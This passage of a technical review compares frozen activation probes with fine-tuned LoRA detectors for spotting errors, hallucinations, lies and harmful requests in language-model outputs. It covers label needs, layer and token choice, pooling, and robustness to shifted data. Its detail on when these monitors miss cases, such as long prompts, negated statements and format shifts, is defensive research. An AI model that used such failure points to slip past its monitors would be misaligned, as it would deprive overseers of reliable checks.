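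LoRA also needs fewer labels than its parameter count would suggest, because training starts from a model that can already do much of the task. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) compares a prompted Qwen3.5-4B with the same model after QLoRA, a version of LoRA that stores the fixed weights in compressed form. It measures macro-F1, which combines precision and recall and averages the result over the classes. On one classification dataset, training on 100 labels raised macro-F1 by 20.1 points, and training on 500 raised it by only slightly more, 21.9 points.

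### Learning curves for one method at a time

Kapoor and colleagues trained their fine-tuned detector on between 200 and 20,000 graded answers and tested it on open-ended exam questions. Training on 1,000 answers worked almost as well as training on 20,000. Performance kept improving with more answers, but the gains shrank after about 5,000. They didn't publish the same comparison for the frozen probe, so their results don't show which method works better with few labels. They also set aside 2,000 graded answers to rescale the detectors' scores, and an operator with only 1,000 labels would have to reserve some for this.

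The available learning curves for probes come from related tasks. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) describes a probe that predicts whether a model needs an external tool to handle a request. Its AUROC, averaged over six models, was 0.854 with 90 labels, 0.908 with 225, 0.921 with 450 and 0.936 with 900. In *Role-Break in Attention Heads* (2026), a probe for hallucinations in a model that answers questions about images reached 0.936 with 50 labeled tokens of each class, about 0.03 below its score with the full training set.

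These probes came close to their best performance with a few hundred labels, compared with about a thousand for Kapoor and colleagues' fine-tuned detector. But the tasks and models differ too much for a fair comparison. It may be harder to judge whether an exam answer is correct than whether a tool is needed.

Fine-tuning a separate, smaller model can take more labels. In *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), a classifier based on DeBERTa, a small encoder model, found almost none of the hallucinations when trained on 2,100 labels, with an F1 score of 0.01. The score rose to 0.70 with 5,300 labels and to 0.82 with more. The near-zero score looks more like a failed training run than a shortage of labels, especially since Hussain and Kantarcioglu report that the labels in the dataset it used, HaluEval, can largely be predicted from wording. Repeating the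 run with other random seeds would have helped show which explanation was right.

McKenzie and colleagues compared probes with fine-tuned classifiers for recognising high-stakes conversations. Their probes on Llama-3.3-70B needed about as few labels as a fine-tuned model with a billion weights, and fewer than a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. The 8B model scored higher than the probes when trained on all of the roughly 8,000 examples, so it must overtake them at some point as the number of examples grows. However, the probes had the advantage of a model almost nine times as large, so this result doesn't show how the two methods would compare on the same model.

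The number of parameters did seem to matter among the probes. A probe that averages the activations of all tokens did best on small training sets, while the probes that weight some tokens more heavily needed more data to reach their best scores.

All of those training examples were synthetic. When McKenzie and colleagues continued training a probe on real examples from the test settings, 32 of them raised the average AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and 256 raised it above 0.97, higher than the prompted Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained only on the real examples did worse, even with 256. But the researchers didn't give the real examples to the fine-tuned classifiers, which might have improved just as much.

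### Both methods on the same model

*Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?* (Uddin, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods with different numbers of labels on the same model, RoBERTa-large, a 24-layer encoder. Most of the tasks involved classifying a text by sentiment or topic. The table gives average accuracy on 11 datasets (10 in the row for 2,048 labels). The probes read the last layer. In the last two columns, both methods receive the text followed by a short phrase with a blank for the model to fill in, and fine-tuning trains all the weights.

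| Labels | Linear probe | LoRA | Linear probe with added phrase | Full fine-tuning with added phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 77.3% | 88.4% | 86.5% | 91.9% |
| 128 | 81.6% | 91.2% | 88.1% | 92.8% |
| 512 | 87.2% | 93.4% | 90.1% | 93.9% |
| 2,048 | 89.4% | 93.9% | 91.1% | 94.3% |
| 8,192 | 91.3% | 94.6% | 92.5% | 95.1% |

Fine-tuning beats the probe in every row of the table. Its lead is largest with the fewest labels, although its larger number of trained parameters would suggest the opposite. LoRA leads the plain probe by 11.0 points with 64 labels and by 3.3 points with 8,192. With the added phrase, full fine-tuning's lead shrinks from 5.4 points to 2.5.

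With the smallest training sets, however, fine-tuning also benefited from extra labels. Each method had a validation set, usually of 1,024 labeled examples. The probes used it only to set the penalty, while LoRA and full fine-tuning used it to choose the learning rate and when to stop training. Choosing these settings well can prevent a bad result. Before this selection, 20 of 264 LoRA runs gave nearly every text the same label. An operator with only 64 labels in total can't choose the settings nearly as well.

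With only 16 training and 16 validation examples per class, Uddin and colleagues found that LoRA averaged 86.2% and full fine-tuning without the phrase averaged 84.7%. They didn't test the plain probes in this setting. A richer readout of the frozen model, which combines 12 layers and 17 versions of the input, reached 90.0%, slightly below the 90.5% from full fine-tuning with the phrase. It also requires running the model 17 times per text, so it loses the main practical advantage of a probe.

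*Exact Degeneracy Under Balanced k-Shot Sampling* (2026) finds that methods with little or no fine-tuning have an advantage in text classification when there are only two or three labelled examples per class. The advantage shrinks or reverses as labels are added.

Nobody has published a comparable set of curves for correctness labels. The closest evidence comes from Obeso and colleagues, who used training sets of two sizes. LoRA's AUROC was 0.041 to 0.057 higher than the linear probe's with 2,000 long answers, and about 0.04 higher with the full training set, which contains 22,000 long answers. LoRA's lead was no smaller with less data, but the models differ, and each long answer contains many labeled names and dates, so even the smaller set has many more than 2,000 labels.

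Only parameter counts and results from other tasks therefore suggest that one method overtakes the other at some number of correctness labels. If that crossing point exists, it is probably well below 2,000 long answers of this kind. Finding it would require training both methods on the same model with, say, 50 to 5,000 graded answers, and counting the validation labels in the total.

### When errors are rare

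A large training set can still contain few errors. If a model gets 2% of its answers wrong, 500 graded answers include about ten errors. The formula above suggests that extra correct answers should still help. With five errors and five correct answers, the noise term is k/5 + k/5 = 0.4k. With five errors and 1,750 correct answers, it falls to about 0.2k, the same as with ten of each. More correct answers can't reduce it much further, because nearly all the remaining noise comes from the five errors.

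Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested whether probes improve when they are trained on more negative examples than positive ones. They used probes on Gemma-2-9b to detect spam, with up to 1,750 ordinary emails as negatives, and probes on Llama-3.3-70B to detect lies in the MASK benchmark, with up to 340 honest replies as negatives. With one to ten positives, using all the negatives instead of an equal number of negatives and positives raised AUROC by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for lies. With 50 to 150 positives, it made almost no difference (0.000 and 0.007). These figures are averages for the five best-performing types of probe, which probably makes the results look slightly better than they are.

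Tyagi and Heimersheim also had GPT-4o mini write additional spam emails based on the real ones. Doubling the number of positives this way raised AUROC by 0.026, about as much as doubling the number of real examples. Adding ten or twenty times as many made the probes worse, perhaps because they learned to recognise GPT-4o mini's style.

The benefit of extra negatives was less clear on data from another source. When the email probes had to recognise spam in text messages, the extra negatives raised AUROC by only 0.012 and lowered recall at a 1% false positive rate by 0.031.

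Honest mistakes may also require more examples than these tasks did. Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only emails that the model could classify correctly, and only lies about matters on which it had the correct answer. In both cases, the model already had the information the probe was meant to detect, which a model making an honest mistake often lacks. Tyagi and Heimersheim also didn't test a fine-tuned detector, which might benefit from extra negative examples too.

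### Variety and quantity

An operator can have a language model write thousands of training examples, but more examples of the same kind may add little. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes on 10 to 590 synthetic conversations to recognise high-stakes situations, harmful replies, or replies that follow the user's instruction. Checkervarty tested each on four to six different kinds of conversation and estimated how many examples a probe on Gemma-3-27B needed for half of its eventual improvement. The median was 22 examples for both high-stakes situations and harmful replies, but 164 for replies that follow instructions.

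When the training and test examples were of the same kind, instructions were about as easy to learn as the other two concepts. Half of the improvement took about 11 examples for instructions and 7 for the others. But instruction probes transferred less well to other kinds. A probe trained on one kind of high-stakes conversation had an AUROC of 0.98 on the other kinds, compared with 0.86 for harmful replies and 0.80 for instructions. An operator therefore needs examples of many kinds to train an instruction probe, while examples of one kind are enough to detect most other kinds of high-stakes situation.

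More examples did not make up for a lack of variety. Even with 590 examples, the probes averaged an AUROC of 0.71 when the language models that wrote the examples received only a general definition of following instructions, without a description of the kinds of conversation in the test.

Checkervarty did not test correctness, but some of its instruction tests come close, such as those for replies that contradict or embellish a document supplied by the user. Errors are at least as varied as the replies those tests cover, since a slip in arithmetic has little in common with an invented court case. Checkervarty also cites a 2024 study of truthfulness by Liu and colleagues. In that study, probes trained on 10 examples per dataset were as accurate as probes trained on 800 per dataset, while adding more datasets kept improving them. An operator collecting 1,000 correctness labels should therefore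 probably spread them over many subjects and kinds of question.

### The cost of labels and the cost of training

Labels cost the same whichever detector they are used to train. At the price Obeso and colleagues paid, labels for 1,000 long answers would cost about $700. If an expert has to grade the answers, at two minutes each, 1,000 answers would take about 33 hours.

The methods differ much more in the resources they need for training. For a probe, the researcher runs the model over each answer once and stores the activations. At two bytes per number, an activation with 4,096 numbers takes 8 kilobytes, so 20,000 of them fit in 164 megabytes. The researcher can then fit as many probes as needed without running the model again. Hussain and Kantarcioglu loaded the stored activations for 1,634 examples in 15.6 seconds, and fitting a linear probe to that many examples also usually takes seconds.

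Fine-tuning runs the model on every example many times and passes the error signal back through its layers. Kapoor and colleagues needed one to three GPU-days for each training run on models with 7 to 13 billion weights. Smaller models take less time. Uddin and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, which has roughly 350 million weights, in about two minutes, and their richer readout of the frozen model took longer.

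An operator usually has to train more than once. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, the better learning rate also reduced the standard deviation of LoRA's accuracy between runs from 1.99 to 0.65 percentage points. Trying five learning rates for a detector like that of Kapoor and colleagues would take 5 to 15 GPU-days, while trying five regularization penalties for a probe would take seconds or minutes.

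If experts grade the answers, their time is likely to cost more than the training, and an operator who already has a thousand labels saves little by choosing a probe. Labels are cheap for both methods when a program grades the answers, so training is the larger expense. The probe's lower training cost then matters most to operators who update their models often, since a new model makes different mistakes and its detector usually needs to be retrained on new labels.

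## Which layer and which token to read

A linear probe usually reads one of the thousands of activations that a model computes for an answer. A probe may therefore perform poorly because it reads the wrong layer or token, and moving it would take less compute than fine-tuning the model.

Fine-tuning avoids the problem because training brings the useful information to wherever the readout is. Comparing LoRA with a badly placed probe therefore exaggerates the benefit of adapting the weights.

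### The tokens that contain the answer

Researchers often probe the last token of an answer, because only its activation can draw on the whole text. But the model has little need to carry everything in the text forward to that token. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...". By the end of such a sentence, the model is predicting what to write next about Hartford, and whether Hartford was the right answer may matter little for that prediction.

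Orgad and colleagues call "Hartford" the exact answer, meaning the tokens that, if replaced, would change whether the answer is correct. They trained linear probes on these and other tokens, using the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. The ten datasets included trivia, arithmetic, common sense and film reviews, and the models could write answers of any length. For each token position, they chose the layer that worked best on validation data. The table shows AUROC for the instruction-tuned models on three datasets. In Winobias, the model must identify which of two people a pronoun refers to.

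| Dataset | Model | Last token of the question | Last token of the answer | Last token of the exact answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Mistral | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| TriviaQA | Llama | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Winobias | Mistral | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Winobias | Llama | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Math | Mistral | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Math | Llama | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

Across all 40 combinations of model and dataset, moving the probe from the last token to the exact answer raised AUROC by an average of 0.09. AUROC rose in 38 of them, by as much as 0.32. The exceptions were the two basic models on questions about film roles, where it fell by 0.01 and 0.02.

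For the instruction-tuned Mistral, a probe on the exact answer scored higher on all ten datasets than a probe on the question alone or on the last token of the answer. The question probe beat the last-token probe on five of the ten, so a researcher who had tried only those two positions might have concluded that this model's activations contain little about the answer itself.

Confidence measures also often improve when they are computed over only the exact answer. On Mistral's mathematics answers, a measure based on the lowest-scoring token had an AUROC of 0.51 over the whole answer and 0.71 over the exact answer, compared with 0.92 for the probe. The gap was smaller on Llama's trivia answers, where the probe scored 0.83 and the same measure scored 0.79.

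Finding the exact answer is difficult in practice. For open-ended questions, Orgad and colleagues first searched the text for the reference answer and, if that failed, had a language model pick out the answer given. String matching therefore located most correct answers, and the language model located most wrong ones. If the two methods tend to mark the end of the answer at slightly different tokens, a probe could learn that difference instead of recognising errors.

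An operator who wants to detect errors doesn't have the reference answer. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, call this a chicken-and-egg problem and add that an extra language model requires more compute. The difficulty seems manageable, at least for trivia, since each of the four models Orgad and colleagues tested could extract the answer from 95% to 99% of its own replies. But that test didn't measure how well a probe works on the extracted tokens.

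Wang and colleagues propose reading the last token of the first sentence instead, which a simple rule can find. They found this consistently worked better than reading the last token of the whole output, because the text after the answer is often repetitive or off topic. The rule is less suitable for answers that begin with several sentences of reasoning.

### The best layer varies

The best layer depends on both the model and the task. Mrykhin and Malykh compared detectors at different layers of three Qwen3 models, either just before the model answered or near the end of its answer. The table gives the median position of the best layer, taken over three datasets in the first three rows and over the three models in the last three.

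| | Before the answer: depth | Before the answer: layers from the end | After the answer: depth | After the answer: layers from the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B (28 layers) | 68% | 9 | 68% | 9 |
| Qwen3-8B (36 layers) | 69% | 11 | 69% | 11 |
| Qwen3-32B (64 layers) | 83% | 11 | 89% | 7 |
| TriviaQA | 58% | 15 | 68% | 15 |
| GSM8K | 69% | 11 | 69% | 9 |
| MedQA | 83% | 9 | 89% | 3 |

The best layer was usually between the middle of the model and the end. Mrykhin and Malykh suggest counting back from the last layer, because that distance varies less between models than depth as a percentage of all layers. The median distance still varies a lot between tasks, from 15 layers for trivia to 3 for medical questions probed after the answer. In a 36-layer model, those are layers 21 and 33. Each median comes from only three values, so the table is a rough guide at best.

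Results for other models also favour layers before the last. *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) found that a layer about 75% of the way through the model was roughly optimal for a version of GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues found that the best layer was an intermediate one in every model they tested, but its position varied substantially with the model and dataset.

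Wang and colleagues also looked for a way to choose the layer without training a probe on each one. Their method estimates the intrinsic dimension of the activations at each layer, which is roughly the number of independent ways they vary. For each activation, they find its two nearest neighbours in the dataset and divide the distance to the farther one by the distance to the nearer one. If the dimension is d, the median of this ratio is 2^(1/d), which is 2 for one dimension and 1.07 for ten.

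The intrinsic dimension typically peaks in the intermediate layers and may peak again, often higher, near the end. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first peak reflects meaning and the later one reflects wording, as the model gets close to producing its next token. They therefore pick the layer at the first peak, skipping any peak followed by only a brief dip before the rise continues. They report that this consistently found one of the best layers and that six other criteria did not.

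The method saves little time for a linear probe, because fitting one at every layer is quick. It could be more useful when an operator has too few labels to tell which layer is best.

### A layer can look good and still be wrong

Even a nearly perfect score doesn't show that a probe is in the right layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained linear probes at every layer of four models, using prepared statements instead of the models' own answers. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, probes from layer 4 onward almost perfectly separated true statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" from false ones.

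In layers 4 to 10, however, the same probes ranked nearly every false negated statement as more likely to be true than nearly every true one (AUROC close to 0). A probe would do this if it detected only whether the city and the country belong together. It would label the true statement "The city of Paris is not in Australia" as false because Paris and Australia don't belong together. In the middle layers, the probes began to classify both kinds of statement correctly.

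Poulis and colleagues traced the change by comparing two directions in activation space. Negating the statements swaps the positions of true and false along the first direction but not along the second. At layer 7, the first direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the second for about 10%. Each accounted for about 33% at layer 12, and by layer 16 the second accounted for more than the first.

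Probes needed later layers to classify harder statements. They could recognise correct sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" only at much deeper layers than simple facts. They also needed late layers for statements that required counting, such as how many of five listed cities are in Germany, and the AUROC for these was only 0.82 at layer 25. An operator who picks a layer using simple factual questions may therefore choose one that is too early for questions that require several steps.

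### Choosing the layer fairly

A fair test needs three sets of graded answers. The researcher fits a probe for each layer on the training set, compares the probes on the validation set, and scores only the best one on the test set. All answers to the same question should go in the same set, because otherwise a probe can score well by memorizing the question.

Choosing the layer on the test set makes a probe look better than it is, because the highest score is partly luck. Suppose the probes on all 32 layers of a model have a true AUROC of 0.75, and the test set has 250 right and 250 wrong answers. Each measured AUROC then has a standard error of about 0.022. If these errors were independent across layers, the best of the 32 scores would be about 0.045 too high on average, which is about the size of LoRA's typical advantage over a linear probe in the experiments of Obeso and colleagues. The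 bias is usually smaller than this because neighbouring layers have similar activations, so their scores are correlated. Trying several token positions as well makes the bias larger.

Random starting points create the same problem for nonlinear probes. Kramár and colleagues trained each of their probes from 100 starting points and kept the one with the best validation result. On average, this lowered the test error by 0.8 percentage points compared with a typical starting point. The probe with the lowest test error was often much better still, but identifying it requires the test labels.

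Studies differ in how carefully they choose a layer. Orgad and colleagues chose theirs using validation data, as did Mrykhin and Malykh for their linear probe. Tillman and Mossing describe only a training set and a test set, so they probably based their preference for 75% depth on test results. However, they used that depth for every task, which makes a lucky result less likely than choosing a new layer each time would.

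The validation set has to include the variations that the detector will be used on, such as negated statements and other question formats. If the set contained only affirmative statements, layer 4 of Llama-3.1-8B would look as good as layer 20, because its weakness would go untested.

### Combining the tokens

A detector can also read every token and combine the results, which is called pooling. Let h₁ to hₙ be the activations of an answer's n tokens at one layer, and let sⱼ = w · hⱼ + b be the linear probe's score for token j before σ converts it to a probability. The table compares five methods on the five tokens of "The capital is Sydney." The probe gives "Sydney" a score of 3 and each of the other four tokens, including the full stop, a score of −1. A positive result means the answer is probably wrong.

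| Method | Formula | Result | Probability of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | sₙ | −1 | 0.27 |
| Mean | (1/n) Σ sⱼ | −0.2 | 0.45 |
| Maximum | max sⱼ | 3 | 0.95 |
| Moving average | max mⱼ, where mⱼ = α sⱼ + (1 − α) mⱼ₋₁ and m₀ = 0 | 1.06 | 0.74 |
| Learned attention | Σ aⱼ sⱼ, where aⱼ = exp(q · hⱼ) / Σₖ exp(q · hₖ) | 1.60 | 0.83 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the maximum flags the answer but the mean doesn't, because the low scores of the four ordinary tokens pull it down. The moving average, here with α = 0.5, responds to a high score, but a single token affects it less than the maximum. Learned attention uses a second trained vector, q, to weight each token. In the example, q · h is 2 for "Sydney" and 0 for the other tokens, so "Sydney" gets 65% of the weight.

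Taking the maximum score across tokens works less well on long texts, because every extra token is another chance of a false alarm. If each harmless token has a 0.1% chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others, a correct answer triggers a false alarm 2% of the time at 20 tokens and 63% of the time at 1,000 tokens.

Pooling strongly affected error rates in Kramár and colleagues' tests on requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained a linear probe on the mean and then used it with either the mean or the moving average. On very long prompts, the probe with the mean missed 99% of attacks and wrongly flagged 0.5% of ordinary requests. With the moving average, it missed only 1.7% of attacks but wrongly flagged 13.6% of ordinary requests. A nonlinear probe that averaged scores within windows of ten tokens and took the highest average missed 3.0% of attacks and wrongly flagged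 1.2% of ordinary requests.

An answer with one wrong date among many correct details resembles a long prompt with one harmful request, so averaging over tokens may miss the error too. But Kramár and colleagues didn't test error detection, and a pooling method that works well for harmful requests may not work well for errors.

A linear probe gives the same result whether you average the activations across tokens and then score them or score each token and then average, but the order matters when you take the maximum instead. Tillman and Mossing took the highest value of each activation entry across all tokens, which combines numbers from different tokens into a vector that the model never computed. The resulting probe did worse than one on the last token. Averaging the activations after scaling them to equal length also did substantially worse.

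### Adding a question

In prompted probing, the operator adds a question after the text, such as whether the answer is correct, and reads the activation of the last token before the model would reply. Because the model is about to write "Yes" or "No", its layers are likely to collect the relevant information from earlier tokens at that position, so the operator doesn't have to search for the token that contains it. The model's weights stay frozen, and only the probe is trained.

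Tillman and Mossing, at OpenAI, tested adding a question on GPT-4o with four tasks: detecting harassment, violence and wrong answers to SimpleQA questions, and classifying the sentiment of film reviews. The question improved the probe most when there were few training examples, and less when there were many. Putting the question only after the text worked almost as well as also announcing the task beforehand, and it takes less compute when an operator asks several questions about the same text.

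On SimpleQA, the probes also did substantially better than GPT-4o's "Yes" or "No" answer to the question, even though the prompted probe reads the same token from which the model would reply. Tillman and Mossing say they put little effort into wording the question, so a better prompt might have narrowed the gap.

The probe could succeed on the SimpleQA test by recognising which questions GPT-4o can answer, without judging the answers. Tillman and Mossing sampled five answers per question and kept only questions for which all five were right or all five were wrong, so every answer to a question has the same label.

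The added question might make the model compute something new, or it might only gather information that earlier tokens already contain. To test this, Tillman and Mossing used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each activation as a much longer list of features, most of them zero. They took each feature's highest value across all tokens and trained a probe on these values. This method runs no new computation in GPT-4o, so it can only collect information that is already there. With enough training data, it did about as well as adding the question, which suggests that the question mostly gathers existing information.

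Poulis and colleagues found signs that the wording and position of the question matter. They put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it, then trained probes on the activations at the final colon. These probes pointed in very different directions from probes trained on the bare statements. Most of the difference disappeared when they left out "Answer:", so it came mainly from reading a token at which the model was about to reply. Adding meaningless words before the statement didn't have the same effect on how well probes carried over to other tasks.

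Asking a question didn't always help. In some cases, it lowered the best score or made truth detectable only in later layers. Probes trained on bare statements also often failed on activations that followed a question, so an operator has to keep the wording the same in training and deployment.

### How much of fine-tuning's advantage is placement

This explanation could most easily account for the advantage that Kapoor and colleagues reported, because their frozen probe read only the last layer and was used without an added question.

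Token choice explains less of LoRA's advantage in Obeso and colleagues' experiments, because both detectors scored every token. The layer may still have mattered, since they read layer 30 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 76 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. In the smaller Qwen3 models, the best layers were at about 70% of the depth, except for medical questions, where the best layer was at 89%. If Llama's best layer is also earlier, a linear probe at that layer would have reduced LoRA's lead.

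Mrykhin and Malykh's detector with trained added vectors usually did better than a linear probe on a well-chosen layer, so choosing the layer well doesn't remove the whole advantage of training. But both detectors read a token near the end of the answer, where Orgad and colleagues' probes usually did worse than at the exact answer. The added vectors may therefore have worked partly by moving information to that token.

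Anthropic's tests of a retrained last layer on dangerous prompts showed that adding a question doesn't fully replace training either. A probe with learned attention on the frozen model would have been a closer comparison than a single-token probe because, like that layer, it can gather information from the whole prompt.

To separate the effect of the choice of layer and token from that of new computation, a study would need to train LoRA and a frozen probe on the same model and correctness labels, choose the probe's layer and token on validation data, and test both detectors with and without an added question. None of these studies made that comparison.

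## What happens when the test data differ from the training data

Careful validation can find a good layer and token, but only for data like the validation set. Operators usually train a detector on questions that are easy to grade and then run it on whatever users ask. The difference between the training questions and the users' questions is called a distribution shift.

Either method could plausibly work better on data that differ from the detector's training data. A probe doesn't change what the model learned in pretraining, and it has few parameters with which to overfit a small training set. But if fine-tuning trains the model's layers to check answers, that ability should extend to new kinds of question.

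### How fine-tuning can damage good features

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) makes the case for probes mathematically, using a two-layer linear model. The first layer turns the input x into features Bx, and a readout v turns those into the output v · Bx. B comes from pretraining. A probe keeps B fixed and fits only v, while fine-tuning starts v at zero or at random and adjusts v and B together.

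In a small example, the input is two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the correct output is 2x₁ + 2x₂. The pretrained layer computes one feature, x₁ + x₂, so the readout only has to multiply it by 2. But x₂ is 0 in every training example.

The probe learns from x₁ alone to multiply the feature by 2. It doesn't change the feature, so its output is also correct when x₂ isn't 0.

Fine-tuning adjusts the readout v, which starts at 0, and the feature's two weights, b₁ and b₂, which start at 1. The gradient for b₂ is proportional to x₂, which is 0 throughout the training data, so b₂ stays at 1. The updates to v and b₁ are each proportional to the other's value, so with very small steps v² − b₁² stays at −1. Training stops when v × b₁ = 2, at v ≈ 1.25 and b₁ ≈ 1.60. The fine-tuned model therefore outputs 2x₁ + 1.25x₂, which fits the training data exactly but is wrong whenever x₂ isn't 0.

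Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion. Fine-tuning changes the features along directions in which the training data vary and leaves them alone in all others, and then a single readout has to serve both. For the general case with k features, they prove that

√L ≥ √σ · [ (cos θ / √k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w‖) / (1 + ‖w‖)² − ε ]

Here L is the fine-tuned model's mean squared error on the shifted data, w is the list of weights in the correct function, and σ measures how much the shifted data vary in the direction where they vary least. The angle θ depends on how the pretrained features lie relative to the directions missing from the training data. φ is the readout's initial error, and ε is the distance between the pretrained features and ideal ones. The bound holds at every step of training, so stopping early doesn't avoid the problem. With perfect features (ε = 0), a probe has no error on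 the shifted data.

The remedy is to fit the readout on frozen features before fine-tuning the whole model, which makes φ small. In the example, v would start at 2 and the training error would already be zero, so fine-tuning would leave the parameters unchanged.

Kumar and colleagues tested this on image classifiers. The table shows average accuracy on images like the training data and on shifted images, followed by results for three of the ten shifts.

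| Test images | Fine-tuning | Linear probe | Probe first, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training data (6 datasets) | 85.1% | 82.9% | 85.7% |
| Shifted (10 datasets) | 59.3% | 66.2% | 68.9% |
| Photos, clip art and paintings, after training on sketches | 55.5% | 79.7% | 80.7% |
| Satellite images of Africa and Europe, after training on North America | 32.0% | 36.6% | 36.8% |
| A close imitation of the training set (CIFAR-10.1) | 92.3% | 82.7% | 93.5% |

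The probe did better on eight of the ten shifts. The two exceptions were test sets built to closely resemble the training data. The large gap for sketches exaggerates the effect, because the probe also did better on ordinary test images in that dataset. Without that dataset, the probe would still lead by about 5 points on average. It also stayed ahead, 67.1% to 61.3%, when Kumar and colleagues used the shifted test data to choose the fine-tuned model's settings, which favours fine-tuning.

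They also measured the distortion directly. On one dataset, fine-tuning moved the features of training-like images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of shifted images by 0.0167. Both distances were roughly twenty times smaller when they fitted the readout before fine-tuning.

These results come from full fine-tuning of image models, whereas error detectors for language models mostly use LoRA. The remedy would be easy to apply to a LoRA probe by fitting the linear readout on frozen activations before switching on the LoRA matrices.

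### A change of format

Kapoor and colleagues found the opposite of what one might expect from this theory. They trained detectors on multiple-choice exam questions and tested them on open-ended ones, and vice versa. The fine-tuned detector (LoRA with an added question) did almost as well on the new format as on its own. The frozen probe failed to transfer in the harder direction, from multiple choice to open-ended answers. The fine-tuned detector trained on multiple choice even beat a probe trained on open-ended answers.

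Both results can hold because the theorem assumes good pretrained features. If ε is large, the right-hand side of the bound is negative and rules nothing out. Suppose the correct output in the earlier example is 2x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃. The pretrained feature is still x₁ + x₂, and the training examples vary in x₁ and x₃ but not in x₂. A probe has no access to x₃, so it omits the 2x₃ term. Fine-tuning adds x₃ to the feature and ends at 2x₁ + 1.54x₂ + 2x₃. This again distorts the weight of x₂, but if the three inputs vary equally and independently in the new data, the probe's mean squared error is about 19 times that of the fine-tuned model.

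The frozen last layer seems to lack something like x₃ for open-ended answers. The probe did poorly on these answers even when Kapoor and colleagues trained it on them, so a probe trained on multiple choice had little to transfer. That probe may have learned the model's confidence in a single letter, which has no close counterpart in a written answer.

The two studies also initialize the readout differently. Kapoor and colleagues' fine-tuned detector uses the model's existing next-token predictions instead of a new readout, and these separate right from wrong answers slightly even before training. Its φ is therefore probably smaller than that of a randomly initialized readout.

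The added question may also explain part of the transfer. The probe reads the end of the answer, which is a letter in one format and the last word of a phrase in the other. With the question added, the detector reads the point where the model is about to choose between "i" and "ii", whatever the format of the answer.

In another study, a frozen classifier also scored lower on a dataset with a different format. *Logical Consistency as a Bridge* (2026) trained a classifier of Azaria and Mitchell's design on three datasets and tested it on a fourth, using Llama-3.1-8B. It reports a macro-F1 of 73.9 on TriviaQA but only 56.2 on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU. Training the classifier jointly with a detector based on the model's own verdict about its answer raised these scores to 78.2 and 59.3. MMLU differs from the other datasets in subject as well as format, so the format may not be the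 only cause.

Fine-tuning is therefore the better choice when the answer format may change, but the direct evidence comes from one study of six models, whose probe used only the last layer.

### A change of subject or wording

A change of subject lowers performance much less. Obeso and colleagues trained their detectors on general factual text and trivia, then tested them on long medical answers. Neither method performed worse there, and LoRA kept nearly all of its lead over the linear probe.

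*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tests linear probes on medical questions. Moving to a different medical specialty lowered AUROC by about 0.03, and changing the register (how technical or colloquial the wording is) lowered it by about 0.10. The losses from moving to a different dataset varied. A nonlinear probe did not do meaningfully better, so the losses don't seem to come from the probes being linear. The study concludes that such probes can monitor answers within one dataset but aren't yet a safety check that works across datasets.

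Kapoor and colleagues' fine-tuned detector did about equally well on all four groups of exam subjects, although its training data contained almost no social science. They also tested it on 62 easy programming problems, a type of task its training data did not include. Fine-tuning raised AUROC from 0.66 to 0.85 for Mistral 7B and from 0.47 to 0.70 for its chat version, compared with asking the original model. LLaMA-2 7B solved too few of the problems to give a very meaningful result. Calibration error fell sharply for Mistral 7B but rose by 3 to 5 percentage points for the other two models.

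Fine-tuning a model on one language can make it worse at detecting errors in another. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), LoRA on 5,000 pairs of synthetic examples made Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B much better at detecting hallucinations in Chinese text, but worse on English text and on records of AI agents carrying out tasks. The study attributes the decline to differences in the types of error and the complexity of the context, so language may not be the main cause. Probes trained on the same examples might have declined as much, but the study didn't test this.

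When the test data differ from the training data only in subject, both methods still perform well and LoRA keeps its usual advantage. The medical test by Obeso and colleagues is fairly strong evidence for this, because the comparison is well controlled and the result is the same for both sizes of Llama.

### A change of length

Short answers are much easier to label than long ones, so training a detector on trivia and using it on long text would save work. Obeso and colleagues tested this with linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B. On long text, probes trained on short answers scored about 0.10 AUROC lower than probes trained on long text, and adding more short answers didn't close the gap. The loss was small in the other direction, with probes trained only on long text scoring within 0.05 AUROC of trivia-trained probes on trivia.

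The asymmetry may arise because each trivia example has only one labeled answer, so a probe can do well by recognising whether the model can answer the question. In a long biography, every name and date answers the same question, so the probe has to judge each detail separately. A probe trained on long text has already had to learn this. Obeso and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the data and expect LoRA probes to behave the same way, but they didn't test any. They found that a mixture of long and short examples worked best overall.

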